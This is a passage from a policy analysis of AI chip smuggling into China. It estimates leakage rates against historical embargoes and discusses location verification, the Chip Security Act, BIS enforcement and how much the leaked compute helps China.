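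ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute from demand, by adding up the workloads of its AI industry. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be 13% of the world stock and would make the leakage rate about 24%. The analyst admits to a lot of guesswork. The method also probably understates what demand would be without the embargo, because companies short of chips plan smaller workloads.

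All these rates stop at the end of 2025, and the leak seems to have been large in 2026 too. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, find at least about $11 billion of such trade in public statistics for 2026. They infer that many of the servers contain AI chips, because those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. The inference is reasonable, though the customs code also covers ordinary servers.

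The same research firm, SemiAnalysis, says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. This excludes the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. The Supermicro case allows a rough conversion to H100-equivalents. The $2.5 billion of servers in that case would have needed over 100 megawatts, according to Grunewald (2026) in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, and Epoch AI counts them as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is at most about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, three times Epoch AI's median. Calculating a leakage rate would require the world stock for late 2026, which must be well above 22 million.

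### The converted rates

| Case | Share that still got through | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| UNITA's diamonds, 2000 | Close to 100% | UNITA tried to sell all it mined |
| Central African diamonds, 2018 | 94% to 97% | Dealers would have exported the whole output |
| Western chips in Russia, 2023 | 70% to 80%, or 35% to 40% if demand doubled | All chip prices rose as much as those of two American brands |
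| All coalition goods on Russia's priority list, 2023 | At most 35%, or 18% if demand doubled | Prices rose by 122% |
| Soviet requests, 1976–80 | At most 50% | Agencies met every request by evading controls |
| AI chips in China, to the end of 2025 | About 20%, plausibly 12% to 30% | China would have had 10% to 25% of the world's stock |

The AI row uses Epoch AI's median leak. Across its whole interval, the range is 5% to 73%.

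The table omits the Soviet Union's chip-making equipment, because there is no total from which to calculate a leakage rate, and UNITA's fall in income, which mostly reflects the loss of its mines. It also omits computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, because most of that renting was legal before November 2026 and the chips never reached China. This omission is harder to defend, since Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing.

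The diamond bans were meant to cut the sellers' income, so leakage rates of 97% for diamonds and 20% for AI chips do not mean that the diamond bans failed five times as badly.

### What separates high rates from low ones

Leakage was highest for diamonds, followed roughly by chips for Russia, Soviet technology requests and AI chips, although the ranges for the last three overlap. The number of makers and how interchangeable the units are explain this order about equally well. Rough diamonds carry no markings, and the Central African Republic alone had about 25,000 digging sites. Chips for Russia have part numbers, but chips with the same number are interchangeable, and many resellers handle them. Soviet requests were often for a named product from a single firm. AI chips have serial numbers and come mostly from one company.

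Four cases can't separate these explanations, but their details help a little. Serial numbers on their own did not stop the people in the Supermicro case, who allegedly moved the stickers to dummy servers. Having few makers matters more, because one company can close a whole route. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nobody could give such an order to 25,000 groups of diamond diggers. But the maker has to be willing to enforce the embargo, and Toshiba Machine was not.

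Leakage also seems to depend on how much the target needs, particularly as a share of world trade. UNITA's smuggled stones were 1.25% to 1.5% of the world's supply, and Russia took an almost negligible share of the coalition's exports of listed goods. China would have wanted roughly 15% of the world's AI computing, which is much harder to hide. Grunewald points out that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity, so a little-known Bangkok firm could hardly have been using servers that needed over 100 megawatts. The Soviet case fits less well, because the Military Industrial Commission mostly wanted single items, which should have been easy to get past the embargo, and it still failed to get about half of them in full.

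Every target found at least one country willing to tolerate the trade, so cooperation by neighbouring states does not explain the ranking. It does explain sharp changes on particular routes. India's exports of electronics to Russia collapsed after the American warning to Indian banks. Malaysia's exports of bearings and similar parts to Russia fell from a peak of $20 million in August 2024 to below $1 million a month for most of 2025, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock.

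Malaysia's record on AI chips is harder to interpret. In 2025, under pressure from Washington, it began requiring permits to ship American AI chips. In October 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported the seizure of servers declared as electrical components. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The seizure was worth 0.4% of that gap. The permits may also have deterred some shipments, which seizures don't show.

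The price gap is a poor predictor of leakage. Diamonds leaked most of all, though smuggled stones seem to have sold without a steep discount. The two chip cases do fit the idea that bigger profits draw in more smugglers. Russia paid more than twice the old price for chips and got most of the quantity it used to buy, while Chinese buyers paid a premium of perhaps 30% for AI chips in 2024 and got a much smaller share of what they would have bought without the embargo.

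The Chinese premium also casts doubt on the 20% rate. If smuggled chips cost only 30% extra, companies that badly wanted chips should have bought far more of them. One explanation is that many Chinese companies refused to buy smuggled hardware because they wanted Nvidia's support or feared American sanctions. Another is that China would have bought less than 15% of the world's stock without the embargo, in which case the true rate is nearer 30%.

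Leakage changes mostly in the first few years of an embargo. Russia's recorded imports fell to well under half their earlier level immediately after the invasion, then partly recovered by the end of 2022 as buyers found Chinese suppliers. In the Central African Republic, smuggling rose from about 22% of pre-war output in the first 17 months of the ban to about 71% in 2018. AI chip smuggling was apparently small in 2023, and Epoch AI's estimate of it tripled between 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the leak was roughly flat as a share of Nvidia's output. The Soviet figures cover too few years to test whether leakage changed most in the early years.

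### Four cases that leaked in public

These four cases are well known partly because they leaked. A control that works produces no wreckage, indictments or puzzling customs records, so the average leakage rate of famous cases will be too high for controls in general. Suppose governments had imposed 20 similar controls, of which four leaked 50% and became famous and the other 16 leaked 5%. The average would be 14% across all 20, compared with 50% for the famous four.

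Grunewald and Fist give historical precedent as the first of four reasons to expect AI chip smuggling. Precedent is good evidence that people will try to smuggle chips and that some will succeed. For the reason above, it is much weaker evidence of how many chips will get through.

Known leakage can also understate actual leakage. A control with no known leakage may be tight, or nobody may have looked. Soviet shipyards had the Toshiba machines for more than a year before Western intelligence apparently noticed. Even in a heavily investigated case, the known quantity keeps growing. Epoch AI's list of alleged AI chip diversions totaled about 157,000 chips in April 2026. In November Grunewald relayed a report, based on two sources, that a single network had moved about 240,000, though some of those chips may already be on Epoch AI's list.

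The four cases are also not independent. American officials enforce the controls on both Russia and China, and smugglers in both cases use Hong Kong. A weakness there raises both leakage rates, so the two cases are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

### A starting forecast for a new control

For a new ban on selling a manufactured dual-use good, a reasonable starting forecast is that 10% to 50% of counterfactual demand will get through by the third year, with about 25% as a middle guess. The top of the range is the upper limit for the Soviet case, and the Russian chip rate is just below it if demand doubled. The bottom is close to the AI chip rate at the highest assumed Chinese demand, lowered slightly because famous failures are overrepresented among the cases. The range is a judgement from very few cases, so a result outside it would not be very surprising. The Russian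 chip rate would be above it if demand had not grown during the war.

The first adjustments to a leakage estimate should be for the number of sellers and the size of the target's need. If the good is cheap and thousands of resellers stock it, 35% to 80% is a better range. If one cooperative company makes nearly all of it and the target wants a large share of world output, 5% to 30% is better. For a ban on buying a mined good, the estimate should start above 90%, at least where the state is weak and neighbours can sell the good as their own.

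The forecast covers quantity, so it is little use for keystone equipment. It also assumes that enforcement stays about the same. A credible new threat to foreign banks, for example, could make the forecast too high. Because demand without the control is itself a guess, anyone using the forecast should write down the assumed demand before the control starts. Afterwards it is too easy to choose a figure that makes the control look like a success or a failure.

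## Which features of AI chips make them easier or harder to control

In October 2023, a year after the first American rule, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) forecast the trade by looking at the chips and the countries they would pass through. It estimated that smugglers could get about 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and governments added no new countermeasures, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is about 280,000 chips, some 50 times the central forecast and above the top of the range. The forecast was based partly on a sense that large-scale smuggling is "harder in practice than it seems from afar". If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, smuggling was easier than the forecast assumed, and some features that look like obstacles have hindered it less than one would expect.

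### Features that favour the controls

AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and three firms make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processors. China has found these companies hard to replace. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

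Chip factories can refuse orders, but customers can lie to them. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, cites the TSMC chips found in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC is not allowed to supply with such chips. A different Chinese designer had reportedly ordered them. US rules now require factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer lacks US approval.

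Unlike a rough diamond, every AI chip has a serial number, but the number helps only if someone keeps a list of who should have each chip. Grunewald and Aird proposed that BIS keep such a registry for controlled chips outside the United States, and inspect a random sample of them or have owners mail them in. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist were still proposing something similar, that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner.

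A registry would also fix the worst problem in measuring leakage, which is that Epoch AI has to guess the detection rate. If officials looked for 1,000 randomly chosen chips and couldn't find 30 of them, they could estimate that roughly 2% to 4% of chips were missing. Epoch AI's interval is wider, from 1.3% to 7% of the world's stock. A real inspection would be less precise because chips disappear by the thousand from a few buyers, so the sample would have to cover many sites.

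AI chips also become outdated quickly. Nvidia began shipping the B200 about two years after the H100, and one B200 counts as 2.5 H100s. By contrast, UNITA's stockpiled diamonds kept their value, and a Soviet shipyard could use its Toshiba machines for many years. A Chinese company that wants to keep up with its American rivals has to keep smuggling newer chips, which gives investigators more chances to catch its suppliers.

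Repair firms in China have weakened the effect of Nvidia's refusal to support diverted machines. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that faulty chips or chip memory had interrupted the training of one model 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year, though some of the faults needed no repair. At that rate, a Chinese company with 10,000 smuggled H100s might have up to 900 to repair or replace each year. Reuters found in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. At that pace and Meta's fault rate, it could keep up with repairs for more than 60,000 H100s.

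Large models need thousands of chips in one place, with enough power and cooling to run them. Grunewald and Aird estimate that a leading AI lab had tens of thousands of chips for its own use in 2023. Ten thousand servers draw about 100 megawatts, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites. Detection doesn't help much inside China, where the authorities have no reason to act on it, but it helps more in third countries, where investigators can compare a buyer's orders with its power supply.

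### Features that favour smugglers

Companies in most of the world can buy AI chips legally, so smugglers have many countries to choose from. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird listed ten places where smugglers were likely to buy them: six in Southeast Asia (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and the Philippines), two in the Gulf (Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), India and Taiwan. They looked for heavy demand for AI chips, weak rule of law, a government that was neutral or friendly to China, and many Chinese speakers, roughly in that order of importance. Their list included four of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out, missing only Brazil.

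The United States could have acted on those routes earlier. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Chip companies and some allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of the smuggling in Epoch AI's estimate took place in 2025.

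The number of resellers probably matters less than it did for Russia. Grunewald and Aird estimated yields for two smuggling routes, which Grunewald and Fist later simulated. In 2025, small orders through shell companies would yield about 1,500 chips and waste about 20% of the buyer's money on smuggling costs, while bulk orders through real cloud companies would yield about 14,000 chips and waste only 3%. Both estimates have very wide ranges, but the ranking seems right. Sellers check bulk buyers more strictly, yet the two largest alleged cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, both involve bulk purchases by large customers.

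A smuggled AI chip, such as an H100, is identical to a legal one, so a Chinese buyer gives up only the warranty and the maker's support. Reselling the chip inside China is legal, so almost all the risk of arrest falls on the people who handle it abroad, whereas drug dealers risk arrest at both ends of the route.

China can also afford to pay for the chips. Chinese technology companies ordered $5 billion worth of still-legal AI chips in 2023, according to Grunewald and Aird. The Soviet Military Industrial Commission's entire annual fund was $1.4 billion in 1980, or about $5 billion in 2023 prices. According to FDD Action, Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. If so, the buyers of smuggled chips include firms that compete directly with American labs and would pay a great deal to keep up.

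### Diamonds by the suitcase, servers by the planeload

Smugglers took about 140,000 carats of diamonds out of the Central African Republic in the 17 months after its suspension from the Kimberley Process. The stones were worth $24 million and weighed about 28 kg, so one traveller could have carried them all in a large suitcase.

The roughly 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case would fill about 10,000 eight-chip servers. Those servers sold for about $2.5 billion, or $250,000 each. Nvidia's own eight-H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the whole order would weigh around 1,300 tonnes.

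| Good | Price | Weight | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African diamonds, 2013–14 | $24 million | 28 kg | About $860,000 |
| One loose H100 card | $25,000 | A little over 1 kg | About $20,000 |
| Eight-chip AI server | $250,000 | 130 kg | About $1,900 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machine | Roughly $200 million | About 180 tonnes | About $1,100 |
| Toshiba milling machine, 1981 | $4.4 million | Over 220 tonnes | Under $20 |

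A kilogram of diamonds is worth about 450 times as much as a kilogram of AI servers. A courier can carry a few loose cards, but anyone smuggling 10,000 servers has to use freight companies, warehouses and invoices. These leave witnesses and records, which help investigators afterwards.

The goods' weight is much less of an obstacle at the border. A large cargo jet could carry the 1,300 tonnes in about a dozen flights, and the alleged sales were spread over two years. Hong Kong's airport handles close to 5 million tonnes of cargo a year, or about 1,300 tonnes every two to three hours. Even in the busiest stretch of the alleged scheme, when $510 million of servers left in about three weeks, the shipments would have weighed only about 270 tonnes.

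### Why nobody has smuggled a complete EUV machine

Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It sold 44 in 2024, to a handful of chipmakers, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Nobody has publicly identified a complete EUV machine that leaked there.

Some of the knowledge and parts have got through. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine partly from components of older ASML equipment. The prototype could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

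AI servers leak and EUV machines don't, mainly because there are far fewer EUV machines and they depend on their maker after the sale. There are few enough for ASML to know where each one is. Its engineers take months to install a machine and keep coming back to maintain it, so a stolen one would probably be useless without ASML's help. An AI server arrives assembled, and a competent technician can have it running soon after plugging it in. Value density can't explain the difference, because the two cost about the same per kilogram. Size alone can't either, because the Toshiba milling machines were even heavier than EUV machines and still reached Leningrad with their maker's help.

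The EUV controls have therefore worked partly because ASML obeys them. They also needed to work better than chip controls do, because a few smuggled EUV machines could help a factory make advanced chips for years, while a few smuggled chips make almost no difference.

Congress is considering whether to use the same dependence on maintenance to control older chip-making equipment, much of which ASML has sold to China legally. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the MATCH Act, which would restrict the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement to get American permission. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. ASML could lose substantial sales, since it expects China to provide about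 20% of its revenue this year.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them or bringing them to China. It can rent computing in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the network, train a model there and download the result. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* describes Chinese companies that have chips installed in a nearby country for this purpose. Renting is not leakage, but it gives the company most of the benefit of a smuggled chip.

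Until November 2026, most remote use of rented AI chips was legal. American export law mainly governs the movement of goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out a computer does not ship it to the customer. BIS (2026) presented its new rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

The rule restricts the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies worldwide. It also covers data centres that buy chips for another purpose and later decide to rent them to a Chinese company.

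"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. At the Supermicro price, those servers would cost about $24 million, and they would draw about a megawatt. A start-up or university can do useful work below the limit, but a leading lab needs tens of thousands of chips. Data centres networked to share work count as one.

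Data centres that already provided significant computing to such companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. It is less clear whether this kind of renting was always legal before the rule, and BIS makes several claims about this that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide, and it supports a law that would give the rule explicit backing from Congress.

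Some analysts, including Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, think the United States should encourage renting out access to AI chips as an alternative to selling them. A provider can cut off a customer if relations worsen, whereas a seller permanently loses control of a chip shipped to Shenzhen. But the customer keeps every model it has already trained. Renting is safer than selling if the threat would develop over several years, but much less so if the worry is one particular training run.

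### How signal timing locates a chip

A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby. In a location check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs the number with a secret key that belongs to it alone and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. The signature identifies the chip, and the time limits how far away it can be:

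distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a signal, the chip is at most 600 km away. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to go there and back. Any chip that replies faster than that is not in Hainan or mainland China.

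A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location. Signals travel through optical fibre at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and network equipment adds delays. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark. That area would include most of China, but the chip might be in Bangkok on a bad connection. The method therefore needs landmarks fairly close to the data centres it checks.

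Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. The checks could not reliably distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, though neither is in China. They also work only when a chip is switched on and connected, so they could not locate chips in unopened boxes in a warehouse, as Megaspeed's missing chips were supposed to be.

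Even so, location checks would be much better than paperwork because they can be repeated every day, whereas a Kimberley certificate or an end-user certificate records what someone declared at the time of export. An owner who suddenly couldn't produce replies from 5,000 chips would have to explain why.

Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It combines signal delays with server data to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). Customers will be able to use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*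 relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

Megaspeed is a neocloud, so the requirement is aimed at the right sort of company, but Fleet Intelligence covers only a little over 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, that would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement, and the announcement does not extend it to buyers who say they will use the servers themselves, as Company-1 reportedly did in the Supermicro case.

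### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group in Congress wants to make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton and others introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and its text has changed several times since. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025), from July, offered several ways to comply. Officials could periodically audit the buyer's site, an American company that kept control of the chips could certify that it still had them, or the chips could answer signals from a trusted landmark server. A late August version (House Rules Committee, 2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require location verification before export, using technology that is already feasible when the Act becomes law.

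The bill would also require companies to report possible diversion and Commerce to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in favour of it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the draft still allowed a choice between site inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Much of the bill's effect would therefore depend on which of these Commerce accepted, since a company statement is only a little better than the end-user certificates that smugglers already sign.

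The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

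On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures proposed for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December, but its chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

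### Objections to tracking chips

The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Since then Nvidia has told customers to use a tool that does much of what the bill would require, which makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for recent chips.

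The security objection is more serious. In August 2025, Nvidia said its chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Some legislators had suggested that chips should be able to shut down remotely if an adversary got hold of them. A location check only reports where a chip is and gives nobody the power to turn it off. It does add software that communicates with outside systems, and such software can have flaws. Grunewald and Fist wanted the export licence to require the owner to prove the chip's location. That requires no secret access, and outsiders can inspect the code. Nvidia publishes Fleet Intelligence as open-source software.

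Customers may also dislike telling an American company, and through it the American government, where their machines are. A timing check reveals very little, because a landmark server needs only a signature and a reply time, and it places the chip within 20 miles at best. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the health of the machines. A bank or a foreign ministry might reasonably accept the timing check but refuse the health monitoring. Lawmakers could meet most of this objection by writing the Act to require only the location.

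Companies have also worried that tracking would cost them foreign sales. China's government has warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible back doors, according to Vietnam Star. Adding tracking could hurt Nvidia's legal sales there, which Faisal puts at $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, all from less advanced chips. Buyers in other countries might switch to suppliers with fewer conditions, though few other companies can offer comparable chips in large numbers.

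Supporters of the Act expect tracking to help sales in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia, because exporters could sell there without fearing that the chips would end up in China. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which a group of companies denied that the bill would hamper American exports.

One reseller's experience fits the supporters' case fairly well. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he feared that the new licence rule was "vilifying an entire region". But he would happily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it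 helped his customers get their licences. For a seller in a country where chip sales already need licences, a reliable location check may be less trouble than waiting for officials to be satisfied some other way.

### Enforcement staff and money

Somebody still has to read the replies and visit the buyers who can't account for their chips. When Grunewald and Fist wrote in mid-2025, BIS spent only about $55 million of its $191 million budget on export enforcement. The enforcement budget had shrunk after inflation, even though BIS had taken on the Russian controls and the AI chip controls since 2022. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual spending on enforcement.

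In 2023, Grunewald and Aird asked for about $50 million more a year. The White House requested $313 million for 2026, an increase of 64%. Congress settled on about $235 million, which is a real improvement but only about a third of the increase requested.

Grunewald and Fist think a larger budget for BIS would pay for itself. Several of the 2024 smuggling cases they reviewed could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, more than BIS's entire budget at the time. But BIS would have to catch companies that can pay, and many front companies own very little. A large server maker or distributor is a better target for fines, though investigators have to show that it broke the rules.

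Whistleblowers could make up for some of the missing staff, since the people who repack servers or write false invoices know far more than any inspector. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to copy a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial markets regulator, that gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The programme has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. Grunewald and Fist also want to let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Senators introduced a bill for a whistleblower programme in April 2025.

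The November 2026 rule will add to BIS's workload, because the agency must now process licences for five more countries and judge which data centres around the world are serving Chinese companies. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether it has the capacity. An understaffed agency could approve applications hastily, which would let more chips leak, or let them pile up, which would hurt buyers like Rudometkin's customers. Location checks would ease the problem because officers could skip most of the sites whose chips respond on time and focus on the others.

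## What a given leak does to compute denial

Compute denial means limiting how much AI computing capacity a state or other actor can obtain. Governments and campaigners want it for different purposes, and a leak that is tolerable for one purpose can defeat another. Some want a rival to have less total computing capacity, while others want to stop it from assembling a cluster large enough to train the most advanced models. Still others want a ban or treaty that keeps every actor, including their own companies, below a fixed limit.

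### Slowing a rival's total compute

A country gets its AI chips from its own factories, from legal imports and from smugglers:

total compute = domestic + legal + smuggled

If smuggled chips make up a third of the total, smuggling has multiplied the lawful stock by 1.5. Because the world's computing capacity grows so quickly, an extra half is worth only a few months of growth:

months gained = doubling time × log₂(total ÷ lawful stock)

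The base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.58, so the leak is worth 0.58 of a doubling time. According to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives a doubling time of seven months for the whole stock, but that average goes back to 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. A one-third leak therefore gains the target a little over five months if computing power doubles every nine months, or four months if it doubles every seven.

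Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 to a lawful stock of about 1.2 million gives a gain of 5.7 months. Across the estimate's interval, the gain ranges from about three to eleven months.

The months gained from a leak have to be compared with the delay that the controls caused. The table measures that delay as how much earlier China would have reached its actual stock if it had kept a constant share of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents.

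| China's share of world stock without controls | Delay if nothing had leaked | Delay with the median leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 2 months |
| 15% | 13 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 17 months | 11 months |

On the 15% assumption, which seemed the most reasonable in the comparison of leakage rates, smuggling undid a bit over 40% of the delay. On the 10% assumption, it undid almost three-quarters. Smuggling shortened the delay by the same six months in each row, so whether the controls were still useful depends mainly on how much China would have bought without them.

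If smuggling keeps pace with lawful supply, the gain stays at about six months. If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the gain would have faded slowly, because China would have kept the chips it had. The old smuggled chips would have added about three months once the lawful stock had doubled, and less than two after another doubling. A crackdown therefore takes a year or more to have its full effect.

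The leak may have mattered more by late 2026. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, should make about 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, according to Epoch AI's study of its plans to 2030. That would bring China's lawful stock to about 2.1 million, not counting other Chinese chipmakers' output or any legal imports. The restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues count in China could also come to about 2.1 million. If both figures are right, smuggling has roughly doubled China's computing power and put it nine months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

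Leaked chips probably speed up a country's AI research by a smaller proportion than they increase its computing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese one might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't run everything in parallel. If the same relationship holds for smaller differences, a leak that increases a country's computing by 50% speeds up its research by a little under 25%. But the gain is almost proportional for running finished models, since 50% more chips can serve about 50% more users or AI agents.

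### Keeping a rival from a frontier-size cluster

The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's list of large data centres shows that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the end of 2025 the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so on paper smugglers had by then brought more computing power into China than any single site in the world contained. How much this helps China build a frontier cluster depends on how many of the chips ended up in one place.

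| Share of the 660,000 in one place | H100-equivalents | Compared with the largest site at the end of 2025 | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 660,000 | 140% | 60% |
| Half | 330,000 | 70% | 30% |
| A tenth | 66,000 | 14% | 6% |

Most smuggled chips appear to be scattered. Newspapers found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, according to Epoch AI. One seller said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The largest resale in Epoch AI's list is 4,800 H100s. A buyer would need about 230 orders of that size to match Colossus 2.

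Scattered chips are less useful for training because each chip works on part of the calculation, and the chips must combine their results before they can begin the next step. If a model has a trillion parameters and each site must send two bytes for every one of them, each site sends two terabytes per step, which would take 160 seconds over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips sit idle for 94% of the time. Even inside one data centre, chips waste part of their capacity waiting for data, and the waste grows with the size of the cluster.

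A determined government could reduce this problem by laying faster lines between a few big sites, or by letting each site work alone for many steps and merging the results occasionally, which usually makes training less efficient. It would also have to get the chips from their owners, who include rival internet companies, universities and army units. Beijing may be able to force companies to pool their chips more easily than Washington could, and Parrack treats this as an objection to relying on America's larger total.

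Pooling chips hardly matters for some work. One or a few servers can run a copy of a model, and a small cluster can test research ideas. So even if controls keep China's smuggled chips scattered, China can still use them to run more AI agents and more experiments.

Big smuggling rings are the main danger. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Supermicro case amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In one building, they would have more computing power than Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000. Prosecutors say the servers went through a network of brokers, which suggests several buyers, though that is a guess. The total leak matters less for preventing a frontier cluster than whether one ring is supplying one customer. About eight rings the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme, all selling to the same lab, would match Colossus 2.

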